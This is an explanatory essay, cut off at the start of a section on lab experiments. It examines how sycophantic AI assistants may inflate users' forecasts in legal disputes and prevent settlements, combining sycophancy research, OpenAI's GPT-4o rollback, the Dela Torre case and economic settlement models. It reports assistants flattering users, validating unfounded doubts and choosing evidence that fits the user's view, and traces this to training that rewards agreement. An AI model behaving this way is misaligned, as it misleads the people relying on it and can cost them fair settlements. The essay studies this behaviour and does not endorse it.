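# How sycophantic AI assistants distort users' beliefs in bargaining and dispute settlement

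## Agreeable assistants and the settlement of disputes

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with or validate its user more than the facts warrant. It matters in legal disputes because people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT whether they are in the right, how likely they are to win and whether to accept an offer. Most disputes end in a settlement rather than a verdict, and whether the parties can settle depends partly on what each expects from a trial. An assistant that makes its user too optimistic about a trial could therefore prevent a settlement that both sides would otherwise have accepted.

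Suppose a warehouse company dismisses a supervisor after eight years and offers her $25,000 to sign away her right to sue. She describes the events to an assistant and asks whether the dismissal was unfair. The reply may use a word, such as "retaliation", that shapes how she thinks of the events from then on. She then asks about her chances of winning if she sued and whether $25,000 is reasonable, and has the assistant draft a reply to the company that could invite a better offer or end the talks. Throughout, the assistant has only her account and not the company's file on her, which may contain warnings and complaints.

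Conversations like hers are already common. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people in the United Kingdom, run by the law-reform charity JUSTICE with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 of those shared their chats. In these chats, some people asked about dismissal, many wanted letters written or sharpened, and others checked up on their own solicitors. One person with a possible medical negligence claim asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view of it. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, so most had some other source that might correct a bad forecast. But only 33.9% of chatbot users had gone to a solicitor, compared with 44.6% of other people with disputes.

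Some lawyers blame chatbots for lost settlements. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* describes employees who refuse reasonable early offers made through ACAS, the British workplace conciliation service. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, reports that claimants arrive with "wholly unrealistic expectations of compensation" and that settlement becomes impossible. Mills & Reeve calls this evidence anecdotal, and both firms are writing for employers.

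### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers define sycophancy differently. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Such a reply can still contradict what the user says. For example, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the assistant answers that they did what was right for them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, note that other studies count agreement with false facts, or a failure to question how the user frames a problem. Their own experiments test active affirmation of the user's views, whether or not it is warranted. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*,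 give the most useful definition for disputes. They count only inappropriate agreement, meaning validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

Under that definition, an assistant can take the user's side without being sycophantic. If the company skipped a hearing that its own contract required, "you have a strong claim" may be correct. But nobody knows the correct answer while the dispute is still open. The nearest substitute is a neutral estimate, a forecast of the outcome by a person or system that does not know which side is asking.

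Tailoring an answer to the user's circumstances is also legitimate if those circumstances are legally relevant. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* illustrates this limit with the case of Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the settlement, and he refused because she had signed a release. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied. Nippon alleged in a later complaint against OpenAI that ChatGPT had drafted the motion. Any answer about her case should have taken account of the release, but not of her hope that the lawyer was wrong. The case alone does not show that her hope influenced the answer, since ChatGPT might have been just as critical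 of the letter if she had not hinted at the answer she wanted. The paper therefore proposes testing a system by giving it the same facts twice and changing only the conclusion the user seems to want.

Hallucination is a different fault from sycophancy. HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk* describes "hallucinated" precedents, legal references that the software has made up. An invented case can hurt the user's side as easily as help it, whereas sycophancy always favors the user's side. Both faults can occur together when an assistant makes up a case that supports its user. Opposing counsel can detect an invented case by looking up the citation, but they cannot check a forecast of "about 80%" that way.

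### How training rewards agreement

Developers start with a model that predicts text and tune it on examples of good replies. People then compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer, and developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices. The developers then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its replies score higher with the preference model. If the people choosing even slightly favor replies that take the user's side, those replies tend to score slightly higher, and the adjustments push the assistant toward agreeing with users.

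Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of this account, and tested it, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They labelled 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data for 23 features and estimated which features predicted the reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. They also examined the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. It scored a persuasive endorsement of a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Optimising harder against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy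 and reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before this stage began, so earlier stages of training must also contribute.

Later work has made human preference look like a weaker cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three datasets of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset drawn from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. In the cases closest to a dispute, which involved invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favored the less agreeable one by 2.3.

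Developers often have another AI model grade replies against written criteria. In the same study, criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness or empathy raised inappropriate agreement in a small model by about 3 points, compared with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it operates. The study found a larger effect after training, when placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. An assistant that remembers months of a user's complaints about an employer may hold a similar profile.

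The best-known public example of a sycophantic assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of ChatGPT users at the time at 500 million a week. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, all of which can make a dispute worse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and the users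 who tried the update liked it, so the company released it.

Users tend to prefer assistants that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not take their side. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to three unlabeled assistants, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those people mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A developer that trains on such ratings or competes for such users has a reason to keep its assistant somewhat agreeable.

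### Settlement and why it usually happens

A settlement is an agreement that ends a dispute without a judge's decision. Typically, one party pays the other in return for a promise not to sue. The parties may reach a settlement by themselves, through lawyers or in mediation, where a neutral person helps them negotiate. The EEOC, the US agency that handles charges of workplace discrimination, offers free mediation and stresses that the mediator does not decide who is right. A mediator therefore cannot make anyone accept a realistic forecast of how the case would end in court. A self-represented (in the United States, "pro se") litigant, who has no lawyer, also lacks a professional adviser to provide such a forecast. Many civil courts have large numbers of these litigants.

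Settling saves both sides the cost of a trial. Suppose the supervisor would receive $60,000 if she won, both sides put her chances at 50%, and each would spend $10,000 on the trial. On average, she would gain $20,000 from a trial ($30,000 minus her costs), and the company would lose $40,000 ($30,000 plus its costs). Any payment between $20,000 and $40,000 leaves both better off than a trial. The company's $25,000 is within this settlement range.

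Few civil cases in the U.S. federal district courts reach trial. U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* shows that 407,379 cases ended in the year to September 2025, and that 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial. A single category of personal injury suits accounts for 162,125 of the 407,379 cases; without it, the share reaching trial is about 0.6%. Among employment civil rights cases under federal law, 98 out of 10,185, or 1.0%, reached trial. In 1990 the share for all civil cases was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. Not all the other cases settled. Judges dismiss some and decide others on the papers, and plaintiffs drop some. The figures also leave out disputes that the parties settled before anyone filed suit.

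The cost of failing to settle is harder to measure, because many lawyers cite client confidentiality and decline to report what real cases cost (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation*, 2013). Hannaford-Agor and Waters's organisation, the National Center for State Courts, instead multiplied the hours that lawyers spend on each task by their billing rates. Hannaford-Agor's *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform* puts the median at $87,515 for an employment case and $43,238 for a car accident claim. Spending is heaviest in discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and at trial, so an early settlement saves the most (IAALS, *Study on Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation Provides Insight*, 2013). In British employment tribunals, an employer may also be able to ask for its costs if the claimant turned down a reasonable offer, according to Penningtons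 Manches Cooper.

People misjudged their chances in disputes long before chatbots existed. Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge what is fair or likely in a way that favours one's own side. The supervisor may well have this bias before she uses an assistant, and so may the company's managers, so it matters how much the assistant increases or reduces it.

### From agreeable advice to a failed bargain

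The suspected harm involves four steps: the assistant favours the user, the user's estimate of winning or of the award rises, the two sides' estimates move apart, and bargaining ends without an agreement. The last two steps rest on the economic theory of divergent expectations, in which cases go to trial when the two sides' estimates differ by too much relative to the cost of a trial. Any of these steps can occur even if another does not.

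The first concerns only what the assistant writes. One way to check it is to show the same assistant the same file twice, once as the supervisor and once as the company, and ask each time for that side's chance of winning. The two chances should add up to 100%. If the supervisor hears 70% and the company 55%, they add up to 125%, and the extra 25 points are the role gap. Assistants do not favour the user in every conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, and in 18% of those in which the user pushed back. The supervisor may well get an answer that isn't sycophantic, though this is less likely if she argues.

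A biased reply must then change the user's mind. Belief inflation is the rise in a user's estimate that the assistant causes and the facts do not justify. A biased reply may cause none if the user distrusts it, hears otherwise from a union representative, or was already as confident as the assistant. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a conflict with an agreeable assistant felt more in the right afterwards. But in an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeable assistant did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral assistant did. Feeling in the right, blaming an opponent and expecting to win in court are separate judgments, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

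An inflated estimate does not always push the parties apart. A supervisor who was far too pessimistic at first may end up closer to the company's forecast. But if the company's managers also consult an agreeable assistant, the two sides' forecasts move away from each other.

A wider gap between the two sides' estimates does not always prevent a deal. If the supervisor's estimate rises from 50% to 70% while the company's stays the same, a trial is now worth $32,000 to her. She refuses the $25,000, but any figure between $32,000 and $40,000 would still suit both sides, and the advice may lead her to bargain harder and get a larger payment. At 90%, a trial is worth $44,000 to her, which is more than the company would pay to avoid one, so no settlement would suit both sides.

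An impasse after a chat with an assistant can also have other causes, such as anger, principle or bluffing. The assistant may contribute without inflating anyone's beliefs, by drafting letters and court papers for free. If that cuts the supervisor's trial costs from $10,000 to $2,000, the least she will accept rises from $20,000 to $28,000. She then turns down the same $25,000 offer, even though she still realistically puts her chances at 50%.

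## Theory: when differing expectations prevent a settlement

Since the early 1970s, economists have explained failed settlements by the parties' differing forecasts. William Landes (1971) and John Gould (1973) published early versions of the idea, and Steven Shavell (1982) worked out how the result depends on who pays the legal costs. The theory does not depend on why the forecasts differ, so it applies equally to a forecast from a lawyer, a friend or an AI assistant.

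### The condition for a trial

Let Pp and Pd be the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, so a confident defendant has a low Pd. Let J be the award if the plaintiff wins, and Cp and Cd the plaintiff's and defendant's trial costs. Assume for now that each side pays its own costs whatever the result, which is the rule in most of the United States.

On average, the plaintiff expects PpJ − Cp from a trial and will refuse anything less. The defendant expects to lose PdJ + Cd and will refuse to pay anything more. No settlement range exists if the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum:

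PpJ − Cp > PdJ + Cd

Moving the forecasts to one side and the costs to the other gives the condition for a trial:

(Pp − Pd)J > Cp + Cd

The left side is the parties' disagreement about the case, in dollars, and the right side is what they would save by settling. In *Suit and Settlement Vs. Trial*, the working paper behind his 1982 article, Shavell (1981) stresses that a trial requires the plaintiff to be more optimistic about the plaintiff's case than the defendant is. If both have the same forecast, or the plaintiff is less optimistic, the saving in costs always leaves room for a settlement.

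Suppose an engineer sues his former employer over his dismissal. He would receive $100,000 if he won, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. He puts his chances at 60%, and the company puts them at 40%. He will accept no less than $45,000 ($60,000 minus his costs), and the company will pay no more than $55,000 ($40,000 plus its costs), so they can settle for any amount in that range. A settlement is possible as long as his estimate of his chances exceeds the company's by no more than 30 percentage points (the total costs of $30,000 divided by the $100,000 award). Here the difference is 20 points.

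The condition treats a 60% chance of $100,000 as worth $60,000, but most people would rather have $60,000 for certain, especially if they have little money. Shavell gives the example of a plaintiff with $5,000 in savings and a 76% chance of winning $10,000. A trial would bring him $6,600 on average after costs, yet he would accept $6,400 to avoid the risk. Dislike of risk therefore makes settlement more likely than the condition implies. An assistant that makes a user nearly certain of winning may also remove this caution, because the user sees little risk in going to trial.

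Klerman and Lee point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that parties with no settlement range must go to trial, but parties with one may still fail to agree. Each may, for instance, hold out for a larger share of the range.

### Confidence, awards and costs

An assistant could eliminate the engineer's settlement range by making him 12 percentage points more confident of winning, by persuading him to expect a 20% higher award, or by drafting his documents and saving him $12,000 in legal costs. Any one of these changes would raise his minimum to $57,000, which is $2,000 more than the company will pay.

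| Change from the original case | Engineer's minimum | Company's maximum | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45,000 | $55,000 | $10,000 wide |
| He puts his chances at 72% | $57,000 | $55,000 | None |
| He expects an award of $120,000 | $57,000 | $55,000 | None |
| His trial costs fall to $3,000 | $57,000 | $55,000 | None |
| Each side becomes 6 points more confident | $51,000 | $49,000 | None |

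Expectations about the size of the award deserve as much attention as expectations about winning. The employers' lawyers at Mills & Reeve complained about claimants' hopes for compensation, and an assistant could encourage those hopes while giving a realistic estimate of the chance of success. The role gap would not show this because it compares only chances of winning.

Neither the saving in costs nor the supervisor's free drafting requires sycophancy. But the company cannot tell the engineer's refusal from that of a man whose assistant has flattered him. Cheap drafting, rather than sycophancy, could therefore explain any rise in failed settlements since people began to use chatbots.

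Savings reduce the room for agreement only when they are specific to a trial. In Klerman and Lee's fuller version of the condition, the parties also spend money on reaching a settlement, so the relevant cost is how much more a trial costs than a settlement. If an assistant also makes negotiating letters cheaper, it restores some of the room for agreement that it removes by making trials cheaper.

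Cheap drafting and inflated beliefs can also combine to prevent a settlement. If the engineer's costs fall by $8,000, total costs fall to $22,000 and the parties can tolerate a gap of only 22 points. They still have a settlement range, from $53,000 to $55,000, but three more points of confidence would now eliminate it, compared with more than ten before the saving.

When both sides use assistants, the effects on their forecasts add up. Suppose the engineer's assistant raises his estimate of his chances from 60% to 66%, and the company's assistant raises its estimate of its own chances from 60% to 66%, which lowers Pd to 34%. The gap is now 32 points, and no settlement range remains. Neither assistant alone would have eliminated the range. If only the engineer's estimate had been inflated, for example, a range from $51,000 to $55,000 would have remained. A study of only one party could therefore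 find a modest effect on beliefs and miss the failed settlement.

### When the loser pays

In most of England and Canada, the losing side pays both sides' legal costs. Let C stand for the two sides' costs together. The plaintiff now receives J after a win and pays C after a loss, which is worth Pp(J + C) − C on average. The defendant pays J + C after a loss and nothing after a win, and so expects to lose Pd(J + C). A trial follows if

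(Pp − Pd)(J + C) > C

In the engineer's case, the tolerable gap falls from 30 points to about 23 ($30,000 divided by $130,000), and the settlement range shrinks to between $48,000 and $52,000. It narrows because more money depends on the verdict and each optimistic party expects the other to pay the costs. If each side became two points more confident, the range would disappear. It would also disappear if cheaper drafting saved the engineer just over $5,000, compared with just over $10,000 when each side pays its own costs.

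The result of Shavell's comparison can reverse if the parties disagree about the award as well as the chance of winning. A loser-pays rule also makes a trial riskier, which encourages cautious people to settle. The comparison covers only disputes in which the plaintiff is willing to sue. When each side pays its own costs, suing for $100,000 at a cost of $15,000 is worthwhile if the chance of winning is at least 15%. When the loser pays both sides' costs, the chance must be at least 23%.

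An agreeable assistant may matter more at this earlier point. Suppose another employee has the same possible award and the same costs, but a neutral lawyer and the company would both put her chances at 10%. If each side pays its own costs, she has no reason to sue unless an assistant convinces her that her chances are 20%. She would then accept anything over $5,000, and the company would pay up to $25,000, so they would probably settle. The assistant's flattery would have led to both a lawsuit and a settlement, at the company's expense. Inflated beliefs could therefore produce some additional settlements while preventing others. Under the loser-pays rule, 20% would still be too low for her to sue.

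### Which disputes reach trial

So far we have assumed the engineer's forecasts without explaining how they are formed. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, derives such forecasts from the facts of each case. As Klerman and Lee explain the model, every dispute has a position on a line, according to how badly the defendant behaved. The legal standard is a point on this line, and the plaintiff wins only the cases beyond it. Both parties know where the standard lies, but each sees the position of their own case with some random error. From what they see, each estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and they go to trial if the two estimates are too far apart.

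The same error matters much more in a close case than in a lopsided one. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant thinks it falls one standard deviation (roughly, one typical error) short. The plaintiff then puts the chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points, which would be enough to send the engineer's case to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations further below the standard, the plaintiff would put the chance at about 2% and the defendant at 0.1%. That gap of about 2 points would be too small to prevent a settlement.

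On this account, an assistant that exaggerates the strength of the user's facts would do the most damage in close cases. If it made the facts look better by half a standard deviation, a plaintiff's estimated chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 69% in a close case, but only from 2% to about 7% in a weak one. If the assistant instead added a similar number of percentage points to every user's estimate, it would affect weak cases as much as close ones. Tests on a range of cases could show which happens.

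Priest and Klein's best-known prediction is that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials when the parties' forecasts are very accurate and both sides have the same amount at stake. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this. One problem is that Priest and Klein assumed that 99% of cases settled because only 1% went to trial, which would suggest that the parties forecast almost perfectly. But judges end many cases without a trial, and a better estimate of the US settlement rate is about two-thirds.

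The more general claim that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes has held up well. Klerman and Lee consider David Studdert and Michelle Mello's study of medical malpractice claims perhaps the best test. In that study, experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not.

This selection makes court results a poor guide to how assistants affect beliefs. Plaintiffs who had used an assistant would lose a larger share of their trials if assistants led people with weak cases to refuse good offers. The same would happen if assistants made weak claims cheaper to pursue without making anyone overconfident. And if assistants mostly affected close cases, the share of trials that plaintiffs win might hardly change, even as more settlements failed.

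### Private information as a rival account

Two unbiased parties can also fail to settle if one knows something the other does not. *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms* (Seabury and Talley, 2003) treats optimism and private information as the two main explanations in the economics of settlement. Lucian Bebchuk (1984) and Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde (1986) developed the standard models of private information. *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach, 2013) describes these models in common terms.

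In Bebchuk's model, the uninformed party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the outcome of the case depends on the company's personnel file, which the company has read and the engineer has not. Half of such files hurt the company, and the engineer would then win 80% of the time. The other half help the company, and he would win 40% of the time. The engineer knows these figures, so he correctly puts his chances at 60%.

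The engineer could demand $55,000, which any company would pay, or $95,000. A company with a damaging file would pay $95,000, since it expects to lose $80,000 plus its costs at trial. A company with a helpful file would refuse, and the engineer would then get $25,000 on average from the trial. The higher demand brings him $60,000 on average, so he makes it, and half of such cases go to trial. In those cases he puts his chance of winning at 60% and the company puts it at 40%, as in the original example. A settlement range exists in both examples, but here the engineer risks a trial to try to get more.

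Belief inflation can also cause trials in this model. Suppose that only 35% of files are damaging. The engineer's correct estimate of his chances is then 54%, and the high demand would bring him only $49,500 on average, so he makes the safer, lower demand and every case settles. If an assistant that has heard only his side persuades him that half of all such files are damaging, his estimate rises by 6 points to 60%. He then switches to the high demand, and 65% of companies refuse it. Private information and sycophancy can therefore contribute to the same trial, because flattery can change the risks a person takes when he doesn't know what the other side knows.

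Reinganum and Wilde reversed the roles, so that the informed party makes the offer. A company with a helpful file would like to prove it by offering little, but a company with a damaging file could copy the low offer. Plaintiffs deter this copying by refusing low offers more often. In a version of the model that Gelbach describes, with the engineer's award and costs, a company that would lose 80% of the time offers $65,000, and the engineer refuses 49% of the time. A company that would lose 40% of the time offers $25,000, and he refuses 86% of the time. The size of the offer reveals the company's true chances to him, and he is exactly indifferent between accepting and going to trial. If an assistant explained a low offer away as a bluff, and so led him to think his case even slightly better than the offer implied, he would refuse every time.

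Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, tried to test whether differing expectations or private information causes trials. If differing expectations do, the plaintiffs' share of wins should approach 50% as trials become rarer. If private information does, the informed side should go to trial only when it expects to win, so the share should approach 0% or 100%. The trial data fitted differing expectations. But the results were lopsided in cases that judges decided before trial, which suggests that private information matters early on. Waldfogel argues that early rulings and settlements remove both the likely winners and the likely losers, leaving the uncertain cases for trial.

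Gelbach's results weaken any test of this kind. He proves that any share of plaintiff wins is possible under the divergent-expectations rule, even when both sides forecast very accurately. He also shows that a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce the pattern of beliefs, trials and wins from any other model of litigation, if the stakes and costs vary suitably from case to case. Trial outcomes alone are therefore unlikely to show whether an assistant's flattery caused a trial, so researchers will need to find out what the parties believed.

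The distinction also affects what good advice could achieve. If the engineer is overconfident about facts that both sides know, a more candid assistant could bring his forecast closer to the company's. If the company has a file he has never seen, even a perfectly candid assistant can only warn him that it may exist, which would help him less than seeing it.

### Optimism as an advantage or a delay

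Overconfidence can help the person who has it. Bar-Gill (2002), in *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism*, assumes that equally strong bargainers settle at the midpoint of the settlement range. In the original example, the engineer would receive $50,000. If an assistant raised his estimate from 60% to 68%, the range would run from $53,000 to $55,000 and he would receive $54,000. Each extra percentage point of confidence brings him another $500, because he really would rather go to trial than accept less than the bottom of the range.

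His settlement keeps rising until his estimate of his chances reaches 70%, where he receives $55,000. Above 70%, there is no settlement that both sides would accept, and the case goes to trial. If a neutral estimate of his chances is 50%, the trial brings him $35,000 on average after costs. Going one point above 70% therefore costs him about $20,000, whereas each of the previous ten points gained him $500. An assistant would have to know the company's limit quite precisely to raise his estimate to 70% without risking a trial.

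Bar-Gill argues that competition selects for a moderate amount of optimism. Overly pessimistic lawyers get poor settlements and overly optimistic ones waste money on trials, so both kinds lose business or attract fewer imitators. In his basic model, with each side paying its own costs, the only stable level that everyone can share is C/2J. With the engineer's figures, each side then overestimates its own chances by 15 points. Under the loser-pays rule, the figure is about 11.5 points. At these levels, the settlement range shrinks to a single amount. Everyone still settles, but any further optimism from an assistant would send the case to trial.

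The result changes when Bar-Gill adds uncertainty, in the form of random error in the defendant's estimate of the plaintiff's chances. If the error is small, the best level of optimism is lower than in the basic model, because this leaves some room for mistakes. If the error is large, the best level can be higher. Real disputes always involve some uncertainty, so the model does not imply that every bargain is close to failing.

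The same process probably would not give assistants a useful level of optimism. A lawyer who handles hundreds of cases loses money by misjudging them and may eventually leave the profession, but the engineer will probably sue only once. His assistant's developer does not lose money when his settlement fails, and it trains the assistant partly on users' reactions to its replies, which come long before the case ends. The advantage of optimism also depends on the company recognising how determined he is. If it thinks he is bluffing, it may offer too little even though there are settlements both sides would accept.

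Optimism can also delay a settlement without preventing it. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) summarises several of Yildiz's models of this. In the earliest (2003), the parties are optimistic about their future bargaining power, but they agree immediately if they will remain optimistic for long enough. In the next (2004), they also expect new information to arrive, and each waits for it in the belief that it will persuade the other.

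Vasserman and Yildiz apply this to lawsuits. A decisive piece of evidence, such as an internal memo, may turn up at any time before the trial, and the parties settle as soon as it does. Until then, they can settle or wait. Waiting costs money, but each side thinks the evidence will probably favour its case. They wait if their expectations of the settlement that would follow the evidence differ by more than the cost of waiting.

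Suppose the engineer and the company together spend $2,500 a month while the case is open, on top of the $30,000 for a trial, and the memo takes ten months on average to appear. Waiting for it therefore costs them about $25,000. With equal bargaining power and equal costs, they will settle for $100,000 if the memo proves him right and for nothing if it proves him wrong.

- With the original gap of 20 points, they disagree by $20,000 about what the memo will bring. Waiting is not worth $25,000, so they settle at once.
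- With a gap of 28 points, they disagree by $28,000 and decide to wait. If the memo has not appeared by the day of the trial, they settle then, because a trial would cost them $30,000.
- With a gap of 32 points, they wait for the memo and go to trial if it does not appear.

So an assistant that added 8 points to the engineer's confidence would cause a delay, and one that added 12 points could cause a trial. The loser-pays rule makes both more likely, because it raises the amount that the parties disagree about. Late settlements are common. Vasserman and Yildiz cite figures from Arizona, where 70% of civil cases settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the date itself.

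British law firms that complain about employees refusing reasonable early offers may therefore be describing delays, some of which will end in a settlement once the employees have seen the evidence. Delay is still expensive for both sides. Cheaper drafting can also cause delay. If monthly spending fell from $2,500 to $1,500, waiting would cost only $15,000, and the parties would wait even with the original gap of 20 points. In the model, nobody can dispute what the memo proves. If an assistant helped the engineer explain away a damaging memo, the evidence would not end the disagreement.

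### When a rational user would discount flattery

All of this assumes that the assistant's flattery changes what the user believes, but a sensible person who suspected flattery might ignore the praise. Two papers from 2026 examine the question with Bayesian models, in which users revise their beliefs as probability theory requires.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant what they think and asks for more evidence. A sycophantic assistant draws examples that fit the user's opinion, whereas an unbiased one would ignore the opinion and draw examples from the world as it is. The user's only error is to treat the sycophantic assistant's examples as an unbiased sample. Because they count each example as new support, they become more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

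An engineer who asks for cases like his own could easily receive such a sample, made up of real cases that employees won. Suppose he treats each helpful point as something he would see 60% of the time if he were going to win and 40% of the time if he were going to lose. If he starts with a 60% estimate of his chance of winning, one such point raises it to 69% and a second raises it to 77%. His settlement range ends at 70%, so two well-chosen points are enough to prevent a settlement.

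Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers. The rule was that all the numbers were even, and everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-5.1) showed them another set. When the sets were random examples of the rule, 29.5% of participants discovered it, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, only 5.9% discovered it, and average confidence rose by 5 points. This result was statistically equivalent to the one when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses.

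When the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but didn't tell it which numbers to show, 11.8% of participants discovered the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than a flattering tone. But number puzzles have no stakes and no opponent. The confidence figures are also less certain because 16% of people in the random condition dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% when the chatbot confirmed their guesses.

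In the same paper's model, the average belief in each possibility across many users stays where it started, since some users become surer of one answer and others of another. This happens because the users in the model state opinions at random, in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Belief inflation could still occur in disputes, where people don't choose their statements this way. Plaintiffs mostly tell the assistant that they were wronged, and defendants mostly tell it that they were not. The errors would then not cancel out, and the two sides' forecasts would move apart.

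Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if the user knows about the problem in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each round of their simulated conversations, the user states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. It then either reports one at random or gives the reply that best supports the user's opinion, whether true or false. They varied how often the chatbot gave the supportive reply, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

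When the user was trusting, a chatbot that was sycophantic in only one reply in ten made this happen more often than an impartial chatbot did, and one that was sycophantic in every reply made it happen half the time. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because it could still choose which truths to report.

Warning the user helped much more but did not always work either. The informed user knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. The user soon noticed and stopped trusting the replies when 60% or more were sycophantic, but at rates between 10% and 50%, false certainty was still more common than with an impartial chatbot. The informed user found sycophancy harder to detect in a chatbot that told only the truth than in one that made things up.

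The model also shows how much a party should discount a helpful point from a sycophantic assistant. Suppose the engineer puts his chance of winning at 60% and knows that his assistant looks at two true points about his case and always reports a helpful one if it can. It will find one 84% of the time if he is going to win, and 64% of the time if he is going to lose. A helpful point should therefore raise his estimate only to 66%, rather than the 69% that would be justified if the point came from an impartial adviser. If the assistant has twenty points to choose from, it will almost always find a helpful one, so he should not change his estimate. An unhelpful point should count for more than usual, because it means that the assistant found nothing better. With two points to choose from, it should lower his estimate to 40%, whereas the same point from an impartial adviser would lower it only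 to 50%.

If the engineer discounts the assistant's replies correctly, the frequent small rises in his estimate and the occasional large fall balance out, and the average stays at 60%. If he instead takes the assistant for an impartial adviser, his estimate after one reply averages about 65%, inflated by nearly 5 points even though the assistant has told him nothing false.

The simulated rates of false certainty do not translate directly into rates of failed settlement. The engineer's bargain fails if he moves from 60% to just over 70%, a much smaller error than becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. But the simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while the engineer also receives letters from the company and perhaps advice from a lawyer or mediator.

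How easily a user can detect flattery depends on how often it occurs. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that 50% to 70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic. Anthropic's figure for conversations about personal guidance is much lower, at 9%. The two figures measure different things, but if the rate in disputes is closer to Anthropic's, even users who know about sycophancy may have trouble noticing it.

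The engineer is also less able than the simulated user to detect flattery, because he always writes as the man who was dismissed. The simulated user keeps changing opinion and can notice that the replies change to match. If 60% of the points the engineer hears favour him, he may have a winning case and an impartial assistant, or a losing case and an assistant that flatters him in one reply out of three. He could begin to tell the difference by describing the dispute again as if he were the company.

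## Laboratory experiments on parties' self-serving estimates

The theory of divergent expectations depends on two parties forecasting the same trial differently. Experiments show that this happens easily, even when both parties have read the same documents. In the best-known series, researchers gave students the case file from a lawsuit, put them on opposite sides and had them bargain. The experiments did not involve an AI assistant, so they bear on the last two steps of the suspected harm, from diverging estimates to a failed bargain. They also give some idea of how biased a party is before consulting an assistant.

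### The motorcycle case

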